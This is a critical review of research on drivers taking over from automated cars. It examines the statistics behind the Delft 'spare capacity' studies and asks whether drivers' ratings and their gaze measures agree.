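In the 2024 paper, Liang and colleagues sorted the takeovers into five levels of rated demand and five of rated capability, then averaged the takeover times in each combination. Drivers generally took longer when they rated the takeover as more demanding and themselves as less capable. The average rose from around 2 s at the lowest demand and highest capability to 6.60 s at the highest demand and lowest capability.

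According to the paper's abstract and conclusion, however, drivers needed considerably more time when low demand coincided with high capability, which is when spare capacity is highest. The difference matters because overwhelmed drivers who take over slowly need more time or a simpler scene, while relaxed drivers who take over slowly might need a more urgent warning. The figure fits the rest of the results, so the abstract is probably mistaken. The paper contains a similar mistake where it attributes a small rise in takeover time at the highest spare capacity to drivers who found the takeover hard, since those drivers would have the lowest spare capacity.

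The paper's statistical tests add little to the averages. The paper uses chi-square tests, which compare counts across categories and ignore any order among them. The test for demand has 1,848 degrees of freedom (12 × 154), which is what a table of 13 demand scores by 155 different takeover times would give. The test must have treated 2.31 s and 2.32 s as separate, unordered categories, so it can't show whether drivers took longer as demand rose. The table also has 2,015 cells for only 497 takeovers, or about one takeover for every four cells, and chi-square tests are unreliable when the data are that sparse. The test for spare capacity has 16,478 degrees of freedom, so its table is even sparser.

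In the 2025 paper, Liang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the average takeover times at different levels of perceived spare capacity:

takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × score

A driver with a score of −1 would take 3.34 s, and one with a score of +2 would take 2.35 s. The line explains 96% of the variation in the averages (R² = 0.96).

### Takeover time in single takeovers

In the same paper, the researchers also made predictions for individual takeovers using CatBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. They tested each model on takeovers that were not in its training data.

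| Information in the model | Mean error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 13 driver characteristics | 1.00 s | 0.01 |
| Perceived spare capacity | 0.94 s | 0.13 |
| Both | 0.94 s | 0.14 |

Averaging explains most of the gap between 0.96 and 0.13, because even a weak relationship can fit averages very well. Suppose the variance of takeover times is 100 in some unit, with spare capacity accounting for 13 and everything else for 87. The score then explains 13% of the variance in single takeovers. Averaging over groups of 50 takeovers with similar scores leaves the 13 unchanged but shrinks the 87 to 87 ÷ 50, or about 1.7, because unusually quick and unusually slow takeovers cancel each other out. The score then explains 13 ÷ 14.7, or 88%. With groups of 100, it would explain 94%. The 2024 paper uses nine levels of spare capacity, which would put about 53 of the 479 takeovers in each group.

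The line shows that drivers with more perceived spare capacity tend to respond sooner, and that the relationship is close to linear. It doesn't show how far a single driver will be from the average. Even with the score in the model, the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, is about 1.2 s. That is more than the 0.99 s difference the line predicts between drivers who score −1 and +2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a driver who scores +2 will be slower than a driver who scores −1 in about 28% of comparisons.

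The line is also least useful for the slowest drivers. Even at the lowest possible score of −4, it gives 4.33 s, well below the 6.60 s average in the worst group of the 2024 paper. That group probably contains very few takeovers, since few drivers would rate themselves so low on all five capability statements.

Liang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that predictions from spare capacity alone are feasible and reliable. They object to earlier models of average takeover times because averages hide the differences between drivers, but the same objection applies to their own fitted line. They also report that the score improves R² by more than 1,000% over driver characteristics, but this percentage is large only because the starting value is 0.01. In the summary of a doctoral thesis, Liang calls the predictive power substantial, although the mean error improves by only 0.06 seconds.

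Driver characteristics such as anxiety and trust helped predict the spare capacity score, and the researchers infer that these characteristics influence takeover time indirectly, through the driver's perception of the situation. Their figures are compatible with this, but the characteristics explain only about 1% of the variation in takeover time, so there is hardly any effect for spare capacity to mediate.

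### Spare capacity compared with situation awareness

Takeover time is only one part of the response. In their paper on takeover quality, Liang and colleagues predicted ten outcomes and compared how much spare capacity and situation awareness each improved the predictions. Their baseline model contained only driver characteristics. To this they added either the situation awareness measures, which combine drivers' ratings with gaze before the request, or the spare capacity measures, which combine the capability and demand ratings with gaze after the request. The table shows how much each addition reduced the root mean squared error, and "ns" marks changes that were not statistically significant.

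| Outcome | Situation awareness added | Spare capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8% (ns) |
| Time to first look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (ns) |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Whether the time felt sufficient | 0.3% (ns) | 3.9% (ns) |
| Perceived risk of a crash | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 16.3% | 37.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | −0.8% (ns) | 3.0% (ns) |
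| Maximum steering angle | 3.4% (ns) | 10.0% |
| Maximum acceleration | 0.7% (ns) | 13.9% |
| Maximum deceleration | 2.6% (ns) | 13.1% |

The researchers conclude that situation awareness mainly governs reflexes, such as pressing the button and looking up, while spare capacity governs responses that need thought and the quality of the manoeuvre. Where spare capacity improved predictions, adding situation awareness did not improve them significantly further.

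Some experiments have found a limited role for situation awareness. Jia, Huang and Du found that drivers with better awareness didn't always take over sooner and didn't necessarily brake or steer more gently. Agrawal and Peeta found that awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on its quality, while mental stress made it worse. These results weaken the case for situation awareness as a predictor of takeover quality, but they don't show that capability minus demand is a better predictor, because mental stress is a different quantity.

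Including spare capacity improved the predictions of steering and braking, but only modestly in physical units. The error for maximum steering angle fell from about 20.5 to 18.5 degrees, and the error for maximum deceleration fell from 3.4 to 2.9 m/s². The deceleration error is still large, given that a hard emergency stop reaches about 8 or 9 m/s².

Neither set of measures helped predict minimum time to collision, the outcome closest to safety, and none of the ten outcomes is a collision. Minimum time to collision is an imperfect measure because abrupt braking can lengthen it. Still, the Delft results support a link between spare capacity and smooth, comfortable takeovers much better than a link to avoiding crashes.

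The researchers repeated the comparison with random forests and LightGBM, two other methods that combine decision trees, and found broadly the same pattern. This makes the pattern less likely to be an artifact of one method, but all three methods learned from the same 466 takeovers. Adding spare capacity cut the random forest's error in predicting takeover time by 11.9%, and adding situation awareness cut it by 9.1%, a much narrower gap than in the table. When the random forest predicted whether drivers felt they had enough time, adding spare capacity increased its error by 24%.

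### How the predictors overlap with the outcomes

The largest improvements in the table, for satisfaction and perceived risk, are the hardest to interpret because drivers rated their satisfaction, their worry about a crash and their capability in the same questionnaire, straight after the same takeover. Someone who agrees that they could change lanes fluently and adjust their speed effectively will naturally agree that they were satisfied with how they took over, so the model is largely predicting one answer from others that mean nearly the same thing.

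The simulator measures takeover time separately from the questionnaire, but the drivers' ratings may still depend on it. This is because the statements about responding promptly and having little time left nearly describe how quickly the driver acted.

By a rough calculation, these two statements could account for much of the relationship between the score and takeover time. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for the score and 1.3 s for takeover time, with a correlation of about −0.4, so the score falls by roughly half a point for each extra second a driver takes. Suppose an extra second makes drivers rate the statement about responding promptly one point lower and the statement about having little time left one point higher. The capability average would then fall by a fifth of a point and the demand average would rise by a third, lowering the score by 0.53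 points, which would account for the entire relationship. Drivers probably don't adjust their answers that much, but half the adjustment would still account for half of the relationship. Researchers could test this by refitting the model to the team's published data without the two statements.

Drivers in the slowest group may have changed their ratings even more. If the car keeps its speed, a driver who first acts 6.60 s after the request is 11 m from the crashed vehicles, too close to avoid them. After hitting them, almost anyone would rate the takeover as demanding and themselves as not very capable. Their low spare capacity could be a result of the bad takeover rather than its cause.

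The gaze measures have a related problem, because slower drivers have more time to look in the mirrors. The researchers took the highest steering angle, acceleration and deceleration from the same period, up to the end of the lane change, so a longer manoeuvre also gives a driver more chances to produce an extreme value. Total mirror time was the most important predictor of both maximum steering angle and maximum acceleration, but some of that importance may reflect how long the manoeuvre lasted.

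The different time windows could also explain why situation awareness and spare capacity seem to predict different parts of the driver's response. In Liang and colleagues' study, the measures that used gaze from before the request best predicted drivers' first actions, looking up and pressing the button, while those that used gaze from after the request best predicted what happened later. This pattern would be likely even if both sets of measures captured the same mental state, because measurements usually best predict events close to them in time.

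The predictor and the response overlap almost completely when the response is the driver's first look at the road. The strongest predictor of that look was the number of times the driver had looked at the road before the request, with an importance of 0.46 out of 1. A driver who keeps looking at the road is often already looking at it when the request comes, and so needs no time to find it. This count is useful to a car, but it measures where the driver was looking, not how well the driver understood the traffic.

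Spare attention was also the third most important predictor of these early reactions, both the button press and the first look at the road. The models count it as situation awareness, although it is very close to spare capacity. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine the correlation between the two constructs. Until someone does, it is hard to tell whether spare capacity is irrelevant to a driver's earliest reactions or is already in the models as spare attention.

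### What traffic alone might explain

None of the Delft models of takeover time or quality includes the traffic density or the n-back level. The baseline contains only driver characteristics, which are the same in all nine takeovers, so its prediction for a given driver is the same on an empty road as on a crowded one. Any measure that changes with traffic will improve on this baseline, and both the ratings and the mirror checks do. A self-driving car already detects the vehicles around it, so spare capacity would have to add to that information.

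An earlier experiment in Munich, from which Körber and colleagues took their figures on phone conversations, suggests how much of the driver's response traffic alone can explain. Its 72 participants, half of them young and half elderly, took over at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway, with the same traffic densities as in Delft. They had 7 s to respond before reaching a broken-down vehicle in their lane. As a stand-in for a phone call, half of them played Twenty Questions aloud during the automated drive, guessing animals by asking the experimenter yes-or-no questions.

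| Traffic | Average takeover time | Average minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| No other vehicles | 2.57 s | 2.77 s |
| 10 vehicles per km | 3.42 s | 1.72 s |
| 20 vehicles per km | 3.51 s | 1.59 s |

The published averages and standard deviations imply that traffic density accounted for about 12% of the variation in takeover times, almost as much as the 13% that perceived spare capacity explained in Delft. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in speed, road and participants, but the Delft score may predict takeover time mostly because drivers notice how much traffic there is.

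In the Munich takeovers, drivers responded more slowly in traffic than on the empty road and crashed significantly more often. More than about one takeover in ten ended in a crash. The difference between 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre was small for both measures in the table. A straight line through the three traffic levels would therefore be misleading, and a spare capacity score that keeps falling as drivers see more cars might be too.

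The guessing game had no significant effect on takeover time. It appeared to shorten the minimum time to collision, but the overall test of its effects was not significant. The game clearly occupied the drivers, whose gaze was much less widely spread while they played. One 79-year-old playing the game missed the request while the experimenter was answering a question. The researchers excluded that driver from the analysis and could not rule out a hearing problem.

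Practice might create a link between spare capacity and takeover time in the same way as traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster with practice. If drivers also find each takeover easier than the last, their spare capacity scores rise while their takeover times fall, even if neither affects the other. Changing the order of the scenarios stops practice from favouring one traffic level, but each driver still improves over the session. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some learning may remain. A model that included each takeover's position, from first to ninth, would show how much practice matters.

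### The same drivers in training and test data

A car maker needs predictions for drivers the model was not trained on. The Delft team split the takeovers at random into training and test sets, apparently without keeping each driver's takeovers in the same set, so it mostly tested its models on drivers who were also in the training data.

This matters most for models that contain the 13 driver characteristics, which can identify a driver. It may explain why these characteristics predicted whether the time felt sufficient about as well as anything else did. Drivers rated the time by moving a slider to show how many seconds they would add to the 7 s or take away. Someone who always asks for 2 s more is easy to predict once a model has seen a few of their answers. The researchers attribute the result to stable traits, and list being male, older and more impulsive among the signs that a driver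 wants more time. With so few drivers, these signs could do little more than describe the particular people who asked for the most extra time.

The model that uses only the spare capacity score is much less affected by having the same drivers in the training and test data, since a single score can't identify a driver. Its R² of 0.13 is therefore one of the more trustworthy figures from Delft, although the ratings behind it were still collected after the event. To check how well the models predict the responses of new drivers, the team could train them on all but one driver, test them on that driver, and repeat this for each driver. The team repeated the random split 100 times, which makes the average result more stable but adds no new drivers.

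Some significance tests treat repeated takeovers by the same people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, criticise an experiment by Du and colleagues because its test implied a sample of more than 500, although only 102 people took part. The Delft tests of how traffic and the n-back task affected the ratings likewise treat 497 takeovers from 57 people as independent.

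### Experiments that vary the driver's mental load

Researchers can avoid hindsight by changing drivers' mental load before the request and comparing how they take over. If spare capacity, defined as free attention, matters, drivers under higher mental load should respond later or less well.

Goodridge and colleagues did this at the University of Leeds, apparently in the same experiment as their pupil study, in which drivers watched the road from a Level 2 car with or without a spoken 2-back task. In the critical events, the car ahead braked as the takeover request sounded, leaving 3 or 5 s before a collision.

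The 2-back task raised drivers' ratings of mental demand from about 39 to about 79 out of 100 and reduced the spread of their horizontal gaze from 10.0 to 5.4 degrees. But it had no consistent effect on how soon they braked or put their hands on the wheel, how hard they braked, or how steadily they kept their lane afterwards.

The time budget mattered more. Drivers braked after 1.16 s on average when they had 3 s and after 1.28 s when they had 5 s. With the shorter budget, they also braked almost twice as hard and wandered more within the lane. Part of the harder braking was unavoidable, because the researchers shortened the budget by making the car ahead brake more sharply.

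Only sideways acceleration showed any sign of an effect of load. Loaded drivers steered more gently than unloaded ones with a time budget of 3 s and more sharply with 5 s, but the differences were only about 0.05 m/s². The researchers suggest that load delayed drivers' decisions when they had time to make one, and that with 3 s loaded drivers may have been content just to brake.

These results don't rule out a harmful effect of the load. For brake reactions with the 3 s budget, the estimates are compatible with the load making the part of the reaction time above a fixed minimum anywhere from about 15% shorter to 14% longer. The researchers also excluded takeovers in which drivers collided, already had their hands on the wheel or reacted implausibly fast. They analysed 241 of the 296 takeovers expected from 37 drivers with eight critical events each. If loaded drivers crashed more often, the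 analysis would have missed the most important effect.

Goodridge and colleagues give the explanation that Engström and colleagues proposed for ordinary driving, that load does not impair automatic reactions such as emergency braking. Load should impair lane changes in traffic more, because they require a decision. An experiment they cite by Choi and colleagues partly supports this. Drivers had to steer around a vehicle, and a harder n-back task did not consistently delay their first response. But each step up in difficulty added 300 ms to the time between starting to steer and crossing into the next lane.

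The Delft drivers always had to change lane, so spare capacity was more likely to affect their response than that of the Leeds drivers. The difference between the experiments also suggests measuring what drivers do in the seconds after their first input. Takeover time ends with that input, which may be mostly automatic, and a shortage of attention might appear only afterwards.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How task demands influence driver behaviour in conditionally automated driving*, came closest to testing Fuller's two components separately. They varied task demand through the time budget and the car's lane, and driver capability through non-driving tasks. The non-driving task affected how long drivers took to react, while the time budget and the lane affected how long they then spent processing information. With a shorter budget, drivers processed less and came closer to a collision,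 especially when they had been doing a task that was both visual and mental.

Changes in capability and demand thus affected different stages of the takeover. Perceived spare capacity combines the two into one number, so it could be the same for a driver who is slow to look up from a magazine and one who looks up at once but needs longer to find a gap in the traffic. The first might need an earlier or stronger warning, and the second more time or a slower car.

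## Whether ratings and gaze measures agree

The Delft researchers treat drivers' ratings and eye movements as two measures of the same thing. If that is right, an eye-tracking camera could replace a questionnaire. Otherwise, "spare capacity" refers to two different quantities, and a result for one may not hold for the other. Studies comparing ratings with gaze have had mixed results, partly because they define agreement differently.

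### Three ways to agree

Ratings and gaze measures can agree by rising and falling together across the same takeovers. A driver who reports little spare capacity after a takeover would then also have shown it in their eye movements. A car could use gaze in place of ratings only if they agreed in this way.

Measures can also agree because they respond to the same change in load. In the Leeds experiment by Goodridge and colleagues, a 2-back task doubled drivers' ratings of mental demand, widened their pupils and narrowed their gaze. But measures that respond to the same task can still give different results for individual drivers. Suppose a task raises both rated demand and pupil size by one standard deviation, and the two are otherwise uncorrelated. If half the takeovers involve the task, the task adds 0.25 to each measure's variance of 1, so their correlation is only 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2.

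Finally, both measures can predict the same outcome, such as takeover time. This guarantees even less. If two measures have correlations a and b with takeover time, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Ignoring the sign, the Delft ratings have a correlation of about 0.4 with takeover time. If a gaze measure did equally well, its correlation with the ratings could be anywhere from 0.16 − 0.84 = −0.68 to 0.16 + 0.84 = 1. The range is wide because each measure shares only 16% of its variation with takeover time, and the other 84% of each can be related in any way. Two equally good measures would each need a correlation above about 0.71 with takeover time before they had to correlate positively with each other.

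Ratings and gaze measures could plausibly be negatively correlated. Some drivers may take over slowly because they are overwhelmed, and others because they feel in control and check the mirrors carefully. Ratings would identify the overwhelmed drivers and mirror checks the careful ones, so both measures would predict slow takeovers but give different predictions for most drivers.

Disagreement between ratings and gaze measures can improve predictions of takeover time. If two measures each have a correlation of 0.4 with takeover time and a correlation of r with each other, together they explain 0.32 ÷ (1 + r) of its variation. That is 16% if r is 1, 21% if r is 0.5, and 32% if r is 0. The two measures that best predict takeover time in a car may therefore be a poor choice for measuring a single underlying state.

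### Ratings and gaze in the Delft models

The published Delft results concern agreement on outcomes. Liang and colleagues calculated how much each input contributed to their models' predictions, as shares that add up to 1. The table totals these shares by type of input for the six outcomes that the spare capacity measures helped predict. The ratings are capability, demand and the difference between them.

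| Outcome | Ratings | Gaze | Driver characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with own performance | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Maximum deceleration | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Takeover time | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Perceived risk of a crash | 0.53 | about 0 | 0.47 |
| Maximum steering angle | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Maximum acceleration | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

Ratings contribute more than gaze to predicting satisfaction, risk, braking and, by a small margin, takeover time. Gaze, mostly at the side mirrors, contributes more to predicting steering and acceleration. Much of this pattern may come from how the researchers collected the data, because they used the same questionnaire for satisfaction, risk and the capability ratings, and measured steering and acceleration in the same time window as the mirror checks.

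Braking is the exception, because ratings have more weight than gaze measures even though the simulator measured braking. Drivers who have just braked hard probably remember it when they fill in the questionnaire, even though the simulator doesn't move.

Gaze's large share in the steering model may depend on a few takeovers. The model's average error is about 9 degrees, but its root mean squared error, which large errors inflate, is more than 18 degrees. That gap suggests a few drivers turned the wheel much further than the rest. Liang and colleagues also note that the effect of mirror time on the predicted steering angle has a long tail.

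These importance shares can't show whether ratings and gaze contain the same information. When two inputs are nearly identical, a model built from decision trees will sometimes use one and sometimes the other, dividing the importance between them. The shares of 0.53 and 0.47 for takeover time could therefore come from two nearly identical measures or from two unrelated ones.

The researchers could have distinguished these cases by training one model on ratings, one on gaze and one on both, but they added all the spare capacity measures together. A rough substitute is to compare two of their models of takeover time. The one with driver characteristics and the spare capacity score explains about 14% of the variation. By my calculation from the published errors, the one that adds gaze and uses the ratings in more detail explains about 22%. Gaze therefore probably provides information that the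 score doesn't, but the two models use different methods and slightly different sets of takeovers. The extra information may only be that slow drivers have longer to look around.

Liang and colleagues describe drivers who steer hard as having low spare capacity, as shown by more mirror checks and lower ratings. This wording suggests that the same drivers did both. The evidence is a plot of SHAP values, which estimate how much each input raises or lowers a prediction. The plot shows each input separately, so it would look much the same if the drivers who checked their mirrors often and those who gave low ratings were different people.

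Neither the paper nor the conclusions of Liang's thesis report a correlation between ratings and gaze. Earlier in the thesis, Liang suggests that eye movements and heart rate could replace ratings in real time, if researchers first confirm that these measures correlate with drivers' mental states. Liang leaves that test to future work, although the team has already published the data needed to begin it.

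### Studies that compare ratings and gaze directly

The clearest agreement comes from a test on real roads of a system that helps drivers merge into traffic. *Driver Monitoring for a Driver-Centered Design and Assessment* reports that pupil size in this test was strongly associated with drivers' scores on the Rating Scale Mental Effort, a single scale for how much effort a task took. This is surprising, because light affects pupil size so much outdoors.

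Looks at the system's display were harder to interpret, because drivers looked at it more often when they found the system more useful, but also when they rated the mental workload of following it as higher.

In a laboratory experiment described in *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020), workload ratings and a gaze measure barely agreed. Participants followed a moving target with their eyes during an n-back task. Their NASA-TLX ratings differed strongly between difficulty levels, but within each level the correlation between the ratings and how far their eyes strayed from the target was 0.11 to 0.15. Either measure therefore explained at most about 2% of the variation in the other. The work suggests that the relationship may not be linear. Another possibility is that people doing an equally hard task differ little in load, so the remaining differences come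 mainly from how they use the scale and move their eyes.

Results from driving simulators are mixed as well. Wang and colleagues found that drivers who rated their workload higher made more fixations, but their pupils were no larger. Bakhchina and colleagues found that ratings were best at detecting the n-back task, while gaze was best at distinguishing stages of the drive.

Gaze measures can also disagree with each other. *From Raw Gaze to Meaningful Features* (2025) reports that people's blinks were shorter but more frequent in its driving conditions than at baseline. It cites Benedetto and colleagues, who found that blink duration was a more reliable sign of visual workload than blink rate. Drivers' ratings could therefore agree with one of these measures but not the other.

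When ratings and gaze disagree, it is hard to know which is wrong. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* gives a common reason for using objective measures, which is that people often misjudge their own workload, attention or drowsiness. If so, a good gaze measure should sometimes disagree with the ratings, just as a bad one would, so researchers need a third source of evidence, such as a known change in the task.

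### Differences within and between drivers

A correlation can also measure either whether a driver's ratings and gaze change together from one takeover to the next, or whether drivers who generally rate demand high also generally have larger pupils or look in the mirrors more. These two correlations can have opposite signs, as in this invented example with two drivers.

| Takeover | Driver A: rated demand | Driver A: pupil size | Driver B: rated demand | Driver B: pupil size |
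|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 3.0 mm | 1 | 4.0 mm |
| Medium | 4 | 3.1 mm | 2 | 4.1 mm |
| Hard | 5 | 3.2 mm | 3 | 4.2 mm |

Within each driver, the correlation between ratings and pupil size is 1. If a researcher pools all six takeovers, the correlation is −0.66, because driver A has small pupils and tends to give high ratings. This could easily happen in practice, since older people have smaller pupils and may also find a takeover harder.

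Researchers usually account for differences between drivers in pupil size by comparing each driver with their own baseline. Ratings also need a baseline for each driver, because in the Delft study drivers' characteristics explained about as much of the variation in perceived spare capacity as traffic density and the n-back task did.

Even after researchers subtract each driver's average, ratings and gaze would change together with traffic, because dense traffic lowers drivers' ratings of spare capacity and gives them more reason to look in the mirrors. This would happen even if neither measured anything about the driver. Researchers would have to compare takeovers with the same traffic and n-back level to see whether ratings and gaze still agree.

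Delft's 466 usable takeovers could be used to test fairly well whether gaze tracks changes within a driver, since a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about 0.1. They would be much less useful for testing whether gaze identifies the drivers who need more time. For differences between drivers, the effective sample size is the number of drivers, which is fewer than 60, and the margin is about 0.27.

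### Why the measures diverge

Some disagreement between ratings and gaze measures is only measurement error. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8 and a gaze measure had 0.5, the two would correlate at only √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63, even if both measured exactly the same state. A gaze measure based on two or three looks in a single takeover is unlikely to be very reliable.

Other disagreement is real, and psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mainly in cases where people do better at one version of a task but rate it as harder. Wickens and Yeh (1988) argue in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload* that performance depends on how much of their mental resources people invest, how efficiently they use them, and how far their tasks compete for the same resources, while ratings rise mainly with the amount invested and the demands on working memory.

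In Delft, high demand ratings went with slow takeovers, presumably because differences in traffic and skill mattered more than differences in effort. If two equally skilled drivers meet the same crash in the same traffic, the one who tries harder will probably change lane more smoothly and also rate the takeover as more demanding. High ratings would therefore go with good takeovers if effort were the main difference between them.

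*Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) reports three experiments in which ratings depended more than performance did on how many tasks people were doing, and less on whether those tasks competed. Something similar may have happened in the Darmstadt experiment by Müller and colleagues. Participants rated texting as less demanding than listening to a podcast, even though they kept their eyes on a tablet and took longer to take over when texting.

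The theory concerns ratings and performance, so applying it to gaze is an extension. Gaze mostly reflects visual demands, while ratings combine all the demands a person feels. Yeh and Wickens (1984) report in a study for NASA that people gave the demands of responding as much weight in their ratings as the demands of perceiving and thinking. A driver who struggles to get a foot onto the brake may therefore rate the takeover as demanding even while looking in the right places.

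Combining several kinds of demand into one score can also hide agreement between ratings and gaze measures. The Delft demand score averages ratings of mental demand, visual demand and time pressure. Visual load tends to reduce blinking, while mental load often increases it. Blink rate could therefore be closely related to both kinds of load and still not correlate with the average score.

The measures also cover different moments. Wang and colleagues, for example, used eye data from before the request and ratings from after the takeover. A driver who had an easy memory task and then a difficult takeover might show low workload in the eye data but give a high workload rating, and both measurements would be accurate.

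Hancock and Matthews distinguish insensitivity, where one measure stops responding, from true dissociation, where two measures move in opposite directions. On an empty road, drivers have little reason to check the mirrors, so mirror time is close to zero for almost everyone, while ratings can still vary with how nervous the driver is. At the other extreme, the pupils of the busy drivers in Leeds stopped responding to danger. Ratings and gaze may therefore agree best at medium levels of load, and an experiment that covers only easy takeovers could miss the agreement.

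Gaze can also change because the information has moved. *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (Eisma, 2021) describes an experiment in which people looked for conflicts between aircraft, some with the help of an extra diagram. Those with the diagram spent much of their time looking at it and less at other relevant parts of the display. They also detected more conflicts and rated the task as easier, so their long looks at the diagram were not a sign of overload.

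### Whether the concept is needed at all

These disagreements suggest to some researchers that there is no single quantity for ratings and gaze to measure. Dekker and Hollnagel argued in 2004 that many concepts in human-factors research, such as complacency, are folk models that replace one label with another without explaining anything and are too flexible for any result to count against them.

Spare capacity can be criticized as hard to disprove, because its supporters can treat agreement between ratings and gaze as confirmation and explain disagreement by saying that each captures a different side of spare capacity. The name also adds nothing to the prediction, since a model of steering works equally well whether its most important input is called "spare capacity" or "seconds spent looking in the side mirrors".

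In a thesis supervised by de Winter, Eisma takes a similar view, describing some human-factors concepts as speculative and trying to predict performance directly from eye movements. In one experiment, people watched a set of dials and reported when a pointer crossed a threshold. They also took SAGAT, a standard test of situation awareness in which people answer questions about the current state of a task while it is interrupted. Eye movements predicted their performance significantly better than SAGAT did.

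Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008, arguing that workload and situation awareness are distinct, testable concepts supported by a large body of experiments. The best defence of spare capacity against such criticism would be a successful prediction about a new combination of conditions. Suppose lack of sleep lowers a driver's capability from 8 to 6, and dense traffic raises demand from 5 to 7. Fuller's model predicts that the driver can cope with either change alone, which leaves a margin of 1, but not with both, which leaves a margin of −1. A list of correlations between gaze and steering doesn't yield this prediction. The Delft experiment can't test the prediction, because the researchers did not vary drivers' lasting capability.

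Eisma's results also suggest that interpreting gaze requires some theory. Eisma concludes that gaze is a good guide to performance mainly in simpler tasks, and that measuring eye movements does not by itself reveal a connection with performance. In another experiment in the thesis, people judged whether they could cross in front of a car that displayed a message. Longer messages led to more eye movements but did not worsen performance.

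### What would settle the question

The existing Delft data allow a first test of whether situation awareness and spare capacity are separate states. Liang and colleagues measured both, each with ratings and with gaze. If the states are separate, the spare capacity ratings should correlate more strongly with the spare capacity gaze measures than with the situation awareness ratings. If instead the ratings all correlate with each other and the gaze measures do too, the data mainly reflect the method of measurement. The test isn't entirely fair, because one set of gaze measures comes from before the request and the other from after it, but it requires no new drivers.

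A new experiment could remove the main sources of doubt by varying capability and demand separately, for example by testing the same drivers when rested and when short of sleep, in light and dense traffic. A measure that reflects the margin between the two should respond to both changes. If mirror checks increased with traffic but not with tiredness, they would measure only demand. Before seeing how well the drivers steered, researchers would also have to state which direction of change in a measure counts as less spare capacity.

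Timing would need the most care. In some takeovers, the researchers could stop the simulation at the driver's first steering or pedal input and ask for the ratings before the driver knows how the manoeuvre will end. They would use only gaze from before that point, so that both measures cover the same seconds and neither overlaps with the outcome. Other takeovers would continue uninterrupted so that the researchers could measure how well drivers complete them. Drivers might behave differently if they expect a pause, so its timing would have to be unpredictable.

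The number of drivers needed would depend on the question. A sample the size of Delft's, with more takeovers per driver, would be enough to show whether ratings and gaze change together in the same person. Estimating the correlation between ratings and gaze across drivers to within 0.1 would take nearly 400 people. Takeover studies usually recruit far fewer, but Bakhchina and colleagues tested 685 in a driving simulator.

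## Estimating spare capacity in a car before the request

A car can adapt a takeover to its driver only if it can estimate the driver's spare capacity before it issues the request. If it gives some drivers 7 s and others 12 s, it has to choose between them 12 s before the hazard, while the longer budget is still available. The Delft measures come too late for this, because drivers rated capability and demand after the manoeuvre and the gaze measures of spare capacity start only at the request. A second task would give an earlier estimate, but few drivers would want to press a button every few seconds while the car drives itself.

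The car could instead try to predict the driver's rating of perceived spare capacity. In Delft, traffic density, the n-back level and 13 driver characteristics together explained 39% of the variation in the rating, and a car could have most of this information in advance. But the rating explained only 13% of the variation in takeover time. If traffic, task and driver characteristics affect takeover time only through the rating, the prediction would explain about 0.39 × 0.13, or 5%, of the variation in takeover time.

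### Signals a car can pick up

The first driver monitoring systems monitored how people drove. Volvo's Driver Alert, the first in a production car, used a forward-facing camera to detect changes in lane position that suggest drowsiness, according to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a report by the British transport research company TRL. Many later systems detected steering movements typical of tired drivers. Neither method works while the car steers itself, so conditional automation needs sensors that point at the driver. Driver-facing camera systems now monitor fatigue, distraction and whether the driver is available.

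A camera can record where the driver is looking, how they are sitting and what they are holding. What they are holding may be the most useful of these. Holding a device added 1.33 s to takeover time in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. On the line fitted to the Delft averages, perceived spare capacity would have to fall by about four points to add as much. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that detecting a phone in the driver's hand could be more useful than a good estimate of how capable the driver feels. Full hands reduce driver availability in Marberger's sense, although they are a poor indicator of free attention.

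Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, might reveal states that a camera misses. Researchers usually measure both with sensors on the body. Sensors in the steering wheel wouldn't work while the driver's hands are off it, so a car would probably need data from a watch or wristband.

The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) reports a simulator study in which 32 people with an average age of 26 played Tetris while a Level 3 car drove, and took over when it reached its limits. The researchers recorded their glances, pupils, heart rate and skin response, and trained several machine-learning models to predict takeover performance from the data just before each request. A random forest using the last 11 s of data performed best, and windows of 9 to 14 s also worked well. Skin response was the most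 important input, followed by heart rate.

The foundation's summary gives no accuracy figure, so it doesn't show whether the best model was good enough to use. All the participants played the same game, whereas a car would have to compare drivers who are reading, eating or dozing, and a rise in skin response may not mean the same thing in each case.

The best window length is a compromise between a steady measurement and a recent one. At 70 beats a minute, an 11 s window contains about 13 heartbeats, which is few for measuring how the heart's rhythm varies. A window of several minutes would give a steadier figure but would include whatever the driver was doing before picking up the magazine. Other researchers have used windows ranging from 5 s for eye data to 30 s for the Delft measures of situation awareness.

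### Weak links between body and takeover

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, used a 120 s window. Their data seem to come from the same 42 drivers as the pupil study by Wang, Shi and others. Each request came 10 s before the automation switched off for a motorway exit, an accident or fog. The researchers had usable recordings of heart activity, breathing, skin response and eye movements for 812 of the 882 takeovers.

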